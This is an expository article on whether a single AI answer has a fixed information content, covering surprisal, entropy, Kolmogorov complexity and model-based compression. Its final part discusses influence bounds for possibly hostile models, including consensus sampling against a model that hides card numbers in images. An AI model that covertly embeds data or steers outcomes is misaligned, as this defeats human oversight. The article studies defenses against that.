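# Whether a single AI answer has a definite Shannon information content

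## What Shannon information measures and why one message has no fixed amount

Information theory is the mathematical study of storing, compressing and transmitting messages. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its central quantity, Shannon information, is now also used in statistics, physics and computer science. Shannon information is measured in bits, and the less likely a message was, the more bits it carries.

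A single message, such as one answer from an AI system, has no fixed number of bits. The number depends on which other answers the system could have given and how probable each of them was. The same answer may carry two bits under one set of probabilities and nearly seven under another, and both figures are correct. The choice of probabilities matters in practice because an answer's improbability can be used to limit how far the answer changes what happens afterwards, and such a limit is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it.

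### Messages and their source

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) starts from the engineering problem of reproducing at one place a message chosen at another. The designers of a telegraph line do not know which telegrams customers will send, so the line has to work for all of them. For Shannon, the important fact about a message was therefore that it is "one selected from a set of possible messages". He left out meaning because it made no difference to the design.

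If the set of possible messages is finite and every message is equally likely, the size of the set could serve as the measure of information. Shannon preferred the logarithm of that size, as the engineer R. V. L. Hartley had before him. Adding a two-position relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of states the bank can be in, which raises the base-2 logarithm of that number by one. The logarithmic measure also fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. In base 2, the unit is the bit, a word J. W. Tukey suggested, and selecting one of 16 equally likely messages gives 4 bits of information.

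Real messages are seldom equally likely. E appears in English far more often than Q, so telegraphers had long given E the shortest signal, a single dot. Shannon therefore described whatever produces messages as a random process that chooses one symbol after another, with probabilities that may depend on the earlier symbols. Such a process is a source, meaning a set of possible messages with a probability for each (textbooks also say "ensemble"). He tried the idea on English by hand. Picking letters at random with equal probability gave gibberish, but picking words according to how often one follows another gave stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He concluded that a sufficiently complex process of this kind represents a real source well enough.

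A language model works the same way at a much larger scale. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, draws one, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn pieces gives the probability of the whole answer. Theorists approximate these probabilities for a human writer, but a language model computes them as it runs, so a model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings is literally a source.

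Two definitions follow. The surprisal of a message x under a distribution q is −log2 q(x), in bits. A message with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and a message that was certain to come has none. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent messages add up. The entropy of a source is the average surprisal of its messages, with each message weighted by its probability:

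H = Σ q(x) × (−log2 q(x))

In *Elements of Information Theory*, a standard textbook, Cover and Thomas (1991) define entropy by this formula and point out that it depends only on the probabilities, not on what the messages are. One of their examples is a source with four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is 1.75 bits, which is not the surprisal of any of the four messages.

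In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an essay explaining Shannon's theory to a wider public, Warren Weaver (1949) wrote that information relates "not so much to what you do say ...". If a sender has two messages to choose from, the situation has one bit. Weaver called it "misleading (although often convenient)" to attribute that bit to the chosen message, because the concept of information applies to the situation as a whole, while meaning applies to individual messages. In his example, the sender chooses between the complete text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", and a relay that is open for one and closed for the other transmits the choice as one bit. Weaver (1949) repeated the point about the situation as a whole in his *Scientific American* version, and Shannon and Weaver (1949) published the essay and Shannon's paper together in *The Mathematical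 Theory of Communication*.

Weaver's rule is a little too strict. He stated it for equally likely messages, which all have the same surprisal. That surprisal equals the entropy, so the number is the same for a single message as for the whole situation. When the probabilities differ, the surprisals differ too, and it is useful to say that one message was more surprising than another. His warning still holds in that surprisal belongs to a message and a distribution together. A book or an answer by itself has none, which led the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov to propose another measure for single objects.

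### One answer under four distributions

Suppose a town committee asks a language model which of four contract bids, A to D, to accept, and the model answers "D". The answer set, meaning all the answers the model could have given, has four members. To compute a surprisal, the committee needs a reference distribution, which gives a probability for each member of the set. It could reasonably take this distribution from several sources.

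| Reference distribution | A | B | C | D | Surprisal of "D" (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sampling | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.60 |
| A trusted expert panel | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 1.85 |
| The committee's expectation | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.32 | 1.32 |
| A plain count | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first row is the sampling distribution. If the committee put the same question to the model many times under the same settings, it would get "D" about once in a hundred runs, which gives log2(100) ≈ 6.64 bits. The second row gives the probability that a panel of experts the committee trusts would recommend each bid. The third gives the members' expectations of the model's answer before they read it. The last assumes only that there are four permitted answers.

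A committee member who holds a printout with the letter D on it cannot recover any of the four figures from it. The difference between any two figures is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The model's figure exceeds the panel's by 3.32 bits because the panel would recommend D ten times as often as the model does, and log2 of 10 is 3.32. Which distribution gives the higher figure depends on the answer. The model's figure is higher than the count's for "D" but lower for "A", where the model's own sampling gives 0.15 bits and the count gives 2.00. The order reverses for some answer because the probabilities in each row sum to one, so a distribution that makes D more likely makes some other answer less likely.

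The surprisal depends on which answers the committee counts as different. If it distinguished wordings as well as letters, and the model had ten equally likely ways of recommending D, each wording would have probability 0.001 and a surprisal of 9.97 bits.

### What a code can do for one message

The number of binary digits needed to send an answer depends on the code, which assigns a string of zeros and ones, called a codeword, to each possible answer. A useful kind is the prefix code, in which no codeword forms the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. The committee can assign "0" to the answer "D" and send it in one digit, and it could do the same for any other message. Weaver's relay transmits the Bible in one digit, though only to a receiver who already has a copy and knows that it was one of the two possible messages.

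Giving one message a short codeword limits how short the others can be. If the codewords of a binary prefix code have lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on, the sum of 2^−l over all the codewords cannot exceed 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and Cover and Thomas prove it with a tree. Each node branches left for 0 and right for 1, down to depth L, the length of the longest codeword, where the tree has 2^L end points. A codeword of length l is a node with 2^(L−l) end points below it. No codeword lies on the path to another, so no two share an end point, and their end points total at most 2^L. Dividing by 2^L gives the inequality.

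A one-digit codeword for D uses up half of this budget. With the other half, the committee can give A the codeword "10", B "110" and C "111". If the answers follow the model's sampling probabilities, this code needs 2.08 digits on average, which is worse than using two digits for every letter. A code that gives "0" to A, "10" to B, "110" to C and "111" to D needs only 1.14. Compared with this second code, the first saves two digits on D, which comes up once in a hundred runs, but uses an extra digit on A, which comes up in ninety.

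Choosing a code also means choosing probabilities, because the codeword lengths imply a distribution. The code that favours D has exactly the lengths that equal the surprisals when D has probability 1/2, A 1/4, and B and C 1/8 each. In general, any codeword lengths l(x) for which the values 2^−l(x) sum to 1 define a distribution q(x) = 2^−l(x).

The correspondence also runs the other way. Cover and Thomas show that no prefix code can have an average length below the entropy of the source, and that lengths equal to the surprisals would reach the entropy exactly. Surprisal is therefore an ideal code length. Surprisals are rarely whole numbers, but rounding each one up gives what the textbook calls the Shannon code, whose average length exceeds the entropy by less than one digit. That gap can be wide for a single answer. The model's sampling has an entropy of 0.60 bits, while the best prefix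 code needs 1.14 digits on average and uses three digits for D, whose surprisal is 6.64 bits. The gap narrows if the sender encodes many answers together, and a hundred independent answers in one block need an average of less than 0.61 digits each.

### Four quantities with the same unit

Much of the confusion about the information in an answer comes from the fact that people measure at least four different things in bits.

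File size is the most familiar quantity measured in bits. Shannon used the bit for storage as well as for information. A circuit with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such circuits store N bits. In the usual text encoding, the letter D takes up eight bits on a disk, and a 3,000-character justification in plain English takes up 24,000. But if the model attached that same justification every time it recommended D, and never otherwise, the justification would add nothing to the surprisal, because a reader who had seen the letter would already know what followed.

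In the first row of the table, the model's answers carry 0.60 bits on average, but the surprisal of "D" is eleven times that. Engineers seldom run into this difficulty because they work with long messages. As Cover and Thomas explain, the surprisal per symbol in a long sequence from a statistically steady source is almost certain to be close to the entropy, so the average describes nearly every message the source will produce in practice. A single answer drawn from four options, however, can have a surprisal far from the entropy.

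Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X for someone who knows Y. In the textbook's example, two variables with entropies of 1.75 and 2 bits have a mutual information of only 0.375 bits. This quantity is probably closest to what a committee means when it asks how informative some advice is. If the model picked its letter with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 regardless of what the bids contained, the answer "D" would still have a surprisal of 6.64 bits, but the mutual information between the letter and, for example, the identity of the cheapest bid would be zero. Since H(X|Y) is never negative, I(X;Y) cannot exceed H(X), so letters with those four probabilities can carry at most 0.60 bits on average about anything.

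The term "self-information" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Cover and Thomas mention that it sometimes refers to entropy, because the mutual information of a variable with itself equals its entropy. Other writers use it for the surprisal of a single message.

### What is definite

Surprisal is relative to a distribution, but the distribution fully determines the surprisal of "D", so two people who agree on the first must agree on the second. The distribution of the source that actually produces the answers has a special standing among the candidates.

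Let p be the distribution of this true source and q any rival. On a message x the rival saves log2(1/p(x)) − log2(1/q(x)) bits, which is the same as log2 of the ratio q(x)/p(x). It therefore saves k bits or more exactly when the ratio is at least 2^k. Now take the average of the ratio over the messages that the true source produces. Each message contributes p(x) × q(x)/p(x), which is just q(x), and these contributions sum to at most 1 because q is a probability distribution. Markov's inequality, an elementary result in probability theory, covers this situation: a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches a value t with probability at most 1/t, for if it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. Setting t to 2^k gives

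probability under p that q saves k bits or more ≤ 2^−k.

No rival, however clever, can save ten bits or more with a probability above 1 in 1,024.

In the committee's case the answers come from the model, so p is the first row of the table. If the rival is the panel's distribution, it saves 3.32 bits on D, 2.74 on C and 2.32 on B, and loses 1.17 on A. It saves at least 2.32 bits when the answer is B, C or D, which has probability 0.10, below the inequality's bound of 0.20. A rival that puts all its probability on D meets the bound exactly, because it saves 6.64 bits when the answer is D, which has probability 0.01. However, it has no finite code length for the other three answers.

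Cover and Thomas prove that when messages follow p, a code designed for a rival distribution q uses more digits on average than one designed for p, unless q and p are identical. Apart from rounding to whole digits, the average excess is the KL divergence of p from q (they call it relative entropy), which is the average over p of log2 of p(x)/q(x). For the model's answers and the panel's distribution, it is 0.80 bits per answer.

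All this assumes that someone fixed q before seeing the answer. Otherwise the inequality fails. If the four answers were equally likely, someone who saw the answer and then declared that it had been certain would "save" 2 bits every time, whereas the inequality limits this to one time in four. A codebook written afterwards to give "D" a single digit has the same problem, because the sender would have to transmit the codebook too.

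Cover and Thomas state a version for actual codes, whose lengths are whole numbers of digits. For any other code, the probability that it encodes a message in at least c fewer digits than the Shannon code is at most 2^−(c−1), or 1/16 for five digits. This bound is twice the one for surprisals because the Shannon code rounds its lengths up, which can add almost a digit.

Two codes can also be compared by how often each gives the shorter codeword, regardless of how much shorter it is. Congero and Zeger (2023), in *Competitive Advantage of Huffman and Shannon-Fano Codes*, define the competitive advantage of one prefix code over another as the probability that it gives the shorter codeword minus the probability that it gives the longer one. They credit Cover with proving in 1991 that no prefix code has a competitive advantage over the Huffman code, the prefix code with the shortest average length,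 when every probability in the source is a power of one half. The theorem does not cover the model's probabilities, which are not of that form, but the Huffman code in the example, with its average of 1.14 digits, still has a large advantage over the code with one digit for D. The latter gives a shorter codeword only for D, which has probability 0.01. The two codes tie on C, and the Huffman code gives shorter codewords for A and B, which have a combined probability of 0.96.

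Which probabilities have the special standing depends on where the answers come from. If the committee's letter had come from the expert panel, the second row of the table would be the true source and the model's probabilities would be the rival. Compared with the panel's probabilities, the model's would give A 1.17 fewer bits and D 3.32 more. The panel recommends A with probability 0.40, which is within the inequality's limit of 0.44.

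## Kolmogorov's measure for single objects

Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 paper, accepted that probabilities suit large numbers of messages. Engineers at a telegraph office can count how often each phrase occurs in a stream of congratulatory telegrams and use the frequencies as probabilities. A single novel provides no comparable frequencies. Kolmogorov asked whether anyone could reasonably place *War and Peace* in a set of "possible novels" and then assume a probability distribution over that set. As an alternative, he considered treating the scenes as a random sequence whose statistical connections fade within a few pages, but this is hardly true of a novel with a plot.

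Using a set of books that actually exist does not help. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, points out that Dostoevsky wrote at most 16 novels, so *The Brothers Karamazov* would contain at most 4 bits if the set were his novels. Similarly, Kolmogorov noted that if the set were all the species that have ever lived, the hereditary information of any one of them would be less than about 100 bits, which he thought absurdly low.

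### The shortest program

Kolmogorov proposed to measure an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) recounts that Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached the same idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, which needs only the number one million, written in 20 bits, and an instruction to print that many zeros. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Shen shows this by counting. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so among all strings of n bits, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

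The length of the shortest program for a text depends on the programming language, and anyone can design a language that gives a chosen text a short program. Shen describes an interpreter that outputs a chosen string x whenever it reads the single digit 0, which gives x a complexity of 1 bit. Like giving "D" a one-digit codeword, this works for only a few strings at once, because there are few short programs.

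Kolmogorov's main theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. It relies on universal computers, which can imitate any other computer if they receive a description of it. Let U be a universal computer and V any other, and suppose that the shortest program for x on V has K_V(x) bits. Put a description of V, c bits long, in front of that program. U reads the description, imitates V, runs the rest and outputs x. Therefore

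K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c depends on V but not on x. If V is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two measures differ by at most a constant, however long x is. For the programming languages LISP and Java, Grünwald and Vitányi derive the constant from the lengths of two compilers, one for translating in each direction.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer. The definition does not involve probabilities, a set of alternatives, or usefulness. Shen notes that random noise has high complexity although it contains no information in the everyday sense. A page of random letters would therefore have higher complexity than a page of sound advice.

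### Why nobody can compute it

Running all programs in order of length until one outputs x cannot reliably find K(x), because some programs never stop and no general method can tell which ones. A short program that is still running might eventually output x or run for ever.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program would need only the code for computing K, a few lines for the search and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits. Unless the code for K is enormous, the total is far below a billion bits, so a short program prints a string that should have none. If the code is enormous, a larger threshold produces the same contradiction. Shen compares the proof to Berry's paradox about "the smallest natural number that cannot be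 defined by twelve English words", a phrase that would define the number in twelve words.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) note in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity even to within a fixed error. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on the complexity of x, but no algorithm can prove arbitrarily high lower bounds. In *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, an introduction to Kolmogorov's paper, DeDeo calls the proposal a measure that "can never, in the end, be calculated".

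### How complexity relates to entropy

Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures agree on average, provided that the source is simple. Grünwald and Vitányi use the version of complexity in which the programs form a prefix code. For a source with a computable distribution f and entropy H, they prove that

0 ≤ average of K(x) − H ≤ K(f) + a constant,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. The lower limit holds because no prefix code can have an average length below the entropy. For the upper limit, consider a program that contains a description of f followed by the codeword for x in the Shannon code for f. Its length is K(f) plus the surprisal of x, apart from rounding and a constant, and the shortest program cannot be longer.

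The term K(f) can be very large. In Weaver's example, the King James Bible and "Yes" are equally likely, so the source has an entropy of 1 bit, but its average complexity is about half that of the Bible. The theorem still holds because a program that computes this source's probabilities must contain the text of the Bible. A language model is also a complicated source that may take billions of bits to describe. But Grünwald and Vitányi show that the gap between average complexity and entropy shrinks to a constant if the program receives the distribution as an input.

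The shortest programs form a prefix code, so the inequality for the true source also applies to them. Whatever distribution produces the messages, the probability that a single message's complexity is ten or more bits below its surprisal is at most 1 in 1,024.

### One letter, one sentence, one book

The theorem about universal computers does not limit the size of the constant, which matters a great deal for a short answer. In the Russian original, *Три подхода к определению понятия «количество информации»*, Kolmogorov (1965) expected "reasonable" choices of computer to give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. (The 1968 translation wrongly has the estimates "converge on" hundreds of bits.) He therefore considered the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. He also thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence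 0110 contains about 1100. Shen says the same about asking whether a given 15-digit string is more complex than a given 11-digit one, because the answer depends on the interpreter.

Nobody has found a principled way to choose one computer. Bauwens and colleagues mention universal machines on which every complexity is even and others on which every complexity is odd, so a machine of one kind and a machine of the other assign different complexities to every string. They also examine a stricter definition of a universal machine, but for ordinary complexity, without the prefix condition, it allows exactly the same set of complexity functions.

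Kolmogorov complexity gives no usable number for the committee's answer "D". Two bits are enough to pick one letter out of four, and a difference of even 100 bits between the values for two computers would be far larger than that. A plain "yes" or "no" has the same problem.

The choice of computer matters proportionally less for longer answers. In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued, and their success gave upper estimates of between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character for readers who already knew the language and style. (N. G. Rychkova got 0.9 to 1.1.) At roughly one bit per character, a sentence of 100 characters has about 100 bits, less than a difference of, say, 300 bits between two computers. That difference would be an uncertainty of about 10 per cent for the model's 3,000-character justification, and less than a tenth of one per cent for a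 book of 500,000 characters.

### What the question already determines

An answer usually depends heavily on its question, and Kolmogorov's theory can take this into account. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. The difference K(y) − K(y|x) is the amount of information x contains about y.

Kolmogorov illustrated this difference with a table of random digits and a second table that gives the last digit of each one's square. Suppose a user sends a model 10,000 random digits and asks for the second table. Taken alone, the answer has a complexity of about 25,000 bits, or 2.52 bits per digit. Nearly all of that information is already in the question, because a short program can compute the answer from it by squaring each digit and keeping the last digit of the result. The program stays the same length even if the table grows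 to a million digits.

For the committee, conditioning changes little, because the unconditional figure for "D" was already too small to use. It matters more for long answers. Suppose the question states a theorem and asks for a proof. A short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first valid one, so the complexity of that proof given the question is at most a small constant, even if mathematicians had looked for it for a century.

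Kolmogorov wrote that his concepts had "one important disadvantage", which was that they do not account for the difficulty of computing an object from its program. He noted that some objects with short programs would take an unrealistically long time to compute. Leonid Levin later proposed adding the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A search of 2^100 steps then adds 100 bits, so a proof no longer counts as simple if finding it requires such a search.

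### Compressing an answer with a language model

In practice, people estimate complexity by compressing the text. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it are together one way to output the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on its complexity. For text, the best compressors use a language model in place of the Moscow guessers, combined with a method called arithmetic coding.

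Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, turns this method into a definition by replacing the universal computer with the language model. Each possible answer gets a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability. With the model's sampling probabilities, A gets 0 to 0.90, B gets 0.90 to 0.96, C gets 0.96 to 0.99, and D gets 0.99 to 1. A program is a string of binary digits, each of which halves the interval, and it is complete once the remaining piece lies entirely inside one answer's stretch. For D, seven ones leave the piece from 0.992 to 1, which is inside D's stretch, while any six-digit program leaves a piece too wide to fit.

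The complexity of "D" relative to this model is therefore 7 bits, compared with a surprisal of 6.64 bits. Pass proves that the two always differ by less than 2 bits. This measure gives even a single letter a number, but only because it again depends on the sampling distribution. For a model that answered with the expert panel's probabilities, "D" would need only 4 bits.

The two measures also treat conditioning differently. Pass measures a prompt's contribution to an answer as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the prompt multiplies the answer's probability. An engineer's note that raised the probability of "D" from 0.01 to 0.16 would contribute 4 bits. Under Kolmogorov's definition, an extra input cannot raise the complexity by more than a constant, because a program can ignore it. A language model might not ignore a misleading note, so Pass's measure can be strongly negative.

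In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of model affects compression. They sorted a large collection of real conversations between users and language models into 50 topics. They then used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress texts of at least 200 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) from ten of those topics. For each of the ten, they also trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that specialises the model, and tested it on texts it had not seen. The last column below applies their average compression ratios to a text of 200 tokens, which takes about 3,000 bits uncompressed.

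| Compressor | Compressed size as a share of the original | Bits for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard file compressor | 0.77 | 2,310 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 540 |
| With adapters for other topics (average) | 0.13 | 390 |
| With the adapter for the right topic | 0.09 | 270 |

The gzip figure is worse than usual because Rinberg and colleagues applied gzip to tokens instead of ordinary text. The other three rows use the same base model, but the right adapter halves the result. On a second collection of conversations, the right adapter reduced the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10. For programming and technical texts in the first collection, the ratio was 0.28 without an adapter, 0.20 with the wrong ones and 0.10 with the right one.

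All these figures assume that the receiver already has the model. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by treating the model, the division into tokens, the formatting and the coder as one agreed protocol. The compressed length is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the answer's complexity relative to a computer with that protocol built in. The program would have to include the model if the computer lacked the protocol. Mistral-7B has about seven billion parameters, which take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the program would be far longer than the answer. The sender and receiver must also run the model identically, because a small numerical difference can make the rest of the text undecodable.

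A better model may lower the upper bound on an answer's complexity. *Information Capacity* (2025) reports that larger models predict text more accurately and compress it further, but use more computation. Since complexity has no useful computable lower bounds, nobody can tell how much longer a particular answer's compressed form is than the shortest program that produces it, even with the best compressor.

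## How an answer's surprisal limits what the answer can bring about

Once the committee has chosen a reference distribution, surprisal gives it a usable number for "D", which Kolmogorov complexity does not. This number limits how probable the answer can make any outcome.

### The limit for one answer

Let E be an outcome that concerns the committee, such as a default by the contractor it hires, and let P(E | a) be the probability of E after the committee receives answer a. If the answers came from a reference distribution q, the probability of E would be the average of P(E | a), weighted by q:

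P_q(E) = Σ q(a) × P(E | a)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For every answer a, therefore, P_q(E) ≥ q(a) × P(E | a). Dividing both sides by q(a), which equals 2^−(surprisal of a), gives

P(E | a) ≤ 2^(surprisal of a) × P_q(E).

An answer with a surprisal of k bits under q can make an outcome at most 2^k times as probable as it is under q. This limit is an influence bound. It is most useful when q is a baseline, meaning a reference distribution whose consequences people know or judge to be acceptable.

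Suppose the contractor defaults with probability 0.02 after the answers A, B and C, and with probability 0.30 after D. If the expert panel gave the answer, the probability of default would be 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.048. The panel recommends D one time in ten, so the answer D can raise the probability of default at most tenfold, to 0.48. The same calculation works for the other three distributions.

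| Reference distribution | Probability of default under it | Largest factor for "D" | Limit on default after "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted expert panel | 0.048 | 10 | 0.48 |
| A plain count | 0.090 | 4 | 0.36 |
| The committee's expectation | 0.034 | 20 | 0.68 |
| The model's own sampling | 0.023 | 100 | 2.28 (empty) |

The true figure, 0.30, is within all four limits. In practice the committee would not know this figure. It might know only that about 5 per cent of the contractors the panel recommends default, and that the panel would have recommended D one time in ten. Those two facts are enough to calculate the limit of 0.48. The committee does not need to understand the bids or guess why the model chose D, and the limit would hold even if bid D contained a trap that no member could detect.

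The inequality holds for every q, and choosing q means choosing what the answer is compared with, so the four limits do not contradict one another. The limit is 0.48 when receiving "D" is compared with asking the panel, and 0.36, from the plain count, when it is compared with drawing a bid by lot. The model's own probabilities give a limit of 2.28, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

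The limit rules nothing out when the outcome is at least as probable under q as the answer is. With the panel as the baseline, "D" has probability 0.10, so the inequality restricts only outcomes that would follow the panel's advice less than one time in ten. More common answers have tighter limits. For "A", which the panel recommends four times in ten, the limit on the probability of default is 0.12.

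The limit of 0.48 exceeds the true 0.30 because it allows for the case where every default under the panel follows from "D". In fact, the other three letters contribute 0.018 of the panel's 0.048. The limit is exact when an outcome can follow only from "D". For example, if the committee always takes the advice, the town signs with bidder D with probability 0.10 under the panel and with probability 1 after the answer "D". Someone who knows only q(a) and P_q(E) therefore cannot set a smaller limit that holds in general.

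The inequality applies to good outcomes too. If the panel's choice would bring the project in under budget with probability 0.01, the answer "D" cannot raise that probability above 0.10. A rule that blocks answers with high surprisal therefore limits how much good the system can do as well as how much harm.

### The limit for a way of choosing answers

The committee may also want a limit that applies before it reads the answer. That limit depends on how the system chooses, which the sampling distribution p describes. The probability ratio of an answer, p(a)/q(a), is how many times more often the model gives it than the baseline does. The probability of E when the model answers is the sum of p(a) × P(E | a), and each p(a) equals its probability ratio times q(a). Replacing every ratio by the largest one can only increase the sum, so

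P_p(E) ≤ (largest probability ratio) × P_q(E).

With the panel as the baseline, the ratios are 2.25 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D. The largest is 2.25, or 1.17 bits, so the probability of default can be at most 2.25 × 0.048 = 0.108. The model's actual probability is 0.023, lower than the panel's 0.048, because A, the answer with the largest ratio, is safe. The largest ratio does not depend on whether the answer that produces it is dangerous.

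The limit for a single answer is a special case. A system that always says "D" has p(D) = 1, so its largest ratio against the panel is 1/0.10 = 10, the same factor as before.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, 2023) use the ratio version to limit the probability that a model reproduces protected works. For each work, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe model. The probability that the model produces something substantially similar to the work is then at most 2^k times the safe model's probability of doing so. A model that has never seen a long text is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, so the probability stays small even when 2^k is fairly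 large.

### Chance and choice

For long answers, the two versions can differ enormously. Suppose the baseline is a language model that writes a 300-token justification with an average surprisal of 1 bit per token. A typical text from it has a surprisal of about 300 bits, so the single-answer limit on each outcome's probability is its baseline probability times 2^300, a number with 91 digits. That limit is above 1 for any outcome worth considering, so it rules nothing out. But if the system only draws one text from this baseline, p and q are identical, every ratio is 1, and each outcome has exactly its baseline probability.

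The 300 bits in this case come from chance. If a hostile author had composed the same text word by word to bring about a default, its surprisal would be the same, but the author could have used all 300 bits for that purpose. Surprisal includes both chance and choice, and nobody can tell them apart from the text alone. The probability ratio separates them because it also depends on how the system chose the text.

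Copyright law makes a similar distinction. Vyas and colleagues quote the United States Supreme Court's example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems count as original because the likeness is accidental.

A system that makes a limited choice falls between an honest draw and a hostile author. Suppose it draws eight texts from the baseline and releases one of them by any rule. A text must be among the eight to be released, and the probability of that is at most eight times the text's baseline probability. The ratio of its release probability to its baseline probability is therefore at most 8, or 3 bits, although the released text may still have a surprisal of 300 bits. An outcome with a baseline probability of 0.1 per cent can rise to 0.8 per cent at most. The same reasoning applies to the quantilizer, described in the Machine Intelligence Research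 Institute's *New paper*, which picks at random from the best tenth of a baseline's actions and has an expected harm at most ten times the baseline's.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies this idea to a group of models when some may be hostile and it isn't known which. The algorithm draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the candidate with a probability that is high if the models give it similar probabilities and low if only a few of them would be likely to write it. After R rejections, the algorithm declines to answer. If s of the models are safe, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability of one from the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe".

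They also prove that the hostile models have very little control over the answer. The algorithm's answers have the same distribution as those of a procedure in which the safe models alone write R drafts and the hostile models influence only which draft, if any, to release. That is a choice among R + 1 options, or log2(R + 1) bits, however long the drafts are. With R = 3, it is 2 bits.

In one experiment, the group had two ordinary image sources and one that hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released a hidden number. It declined to answer 37 per cent of the prompts with R = 1, 10 per cent with R = 3 and none with R = 4. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12 per cent. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a check on the mechanism that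 uses a deliberately simple attack.

### Why averages do not bound one answer

Entropy and KL divergence are averages, so neither limits what a single answer can bring about. They are tempting substitutes for the largest ratio because people can often estimate them from a modest sample.

If an adviser gives a routine answer 999 times in 1,000 and a harmful one otherwise, the harmful answer has a surprisal of 9.97 bits. An outcome that always follows the harmful answer and never follows the routine one has a probability of 0.1 per cent beforehand and is certain once the harmful answer is given. The adviser's entropy is only about 0.011 bits, and using that figure in the exponent instead of the surprisal would wrongly imply that no answer could raise an outcome's probability by more than 1 per cent of its value.

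KL divergence measures the distance from a baseline, but it fails in a similar way. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, give the exact limit. Sort all answers and their consequences into two groups, those in which E happens and those in which it does not. Sorting in this way cannot increase the KL divergence. If E has probability P under the system and Q under the baseline, it follows that

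P × log2(P/Q) + (1 − P) × log2((1 − P)/(1 − Q)) ≤ KL divergence.

When P is above Q, the left side grows with P, so the largest permitted P makes the two sides equal. With a KL divergence of 1 bit and Q = 0.1 per cent, the largest P is about 16.5 per cent. Issa and colleagues show that some pair of distributions always reaches the limit. In this example, the system gives harmful answers 165 times as often as the baseline (7.37 bits) and all other answers about 16 per cent less often (−0.26 bits). The average, weighted by how often the system gives each kind of answer, is 1 bit.

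A cap of 1 bit on the largest ratio would limit the same outcome's probability to 0.2 per cent. The two caps' limits differ by a larger factor for rarer outcomes. An outcome with a probability of one in a million can rise to nearly 7 per cent under the KL cap, but only to two in a million under the ratio cap.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) offers a formula that is easier to use but slightly looser:

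P ≤ (KL divergence + 1) / log2(1/Q)

For the outcome with a baseline probability of 0.1 per cent, the formula gives 2/9.97, or about 20 per cent. A KL cap is weak because making an outcome a thousand times rarer under the baseline adds only about 10 to the denominator.

A KL cap can still work if the logarithm of the probability ratio is nearly the same for almost all answers. Vyas and colleagues prove that if it stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ, then a KL divergence of k bits gives

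P_p(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × P_q(E) + δ.

This might hold for long texts in which many small differences add up. It does not hold for a system that usually behaves like the baseline and occasionally does something very different, and those rare cases are the ones that δ leaves unprotected. The distinction affects current methods such as *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which combines a model trained only on permissively licensed text with a more capable one that may reproduce protected works. It limits the divergence over the whole text, mainly using KL.

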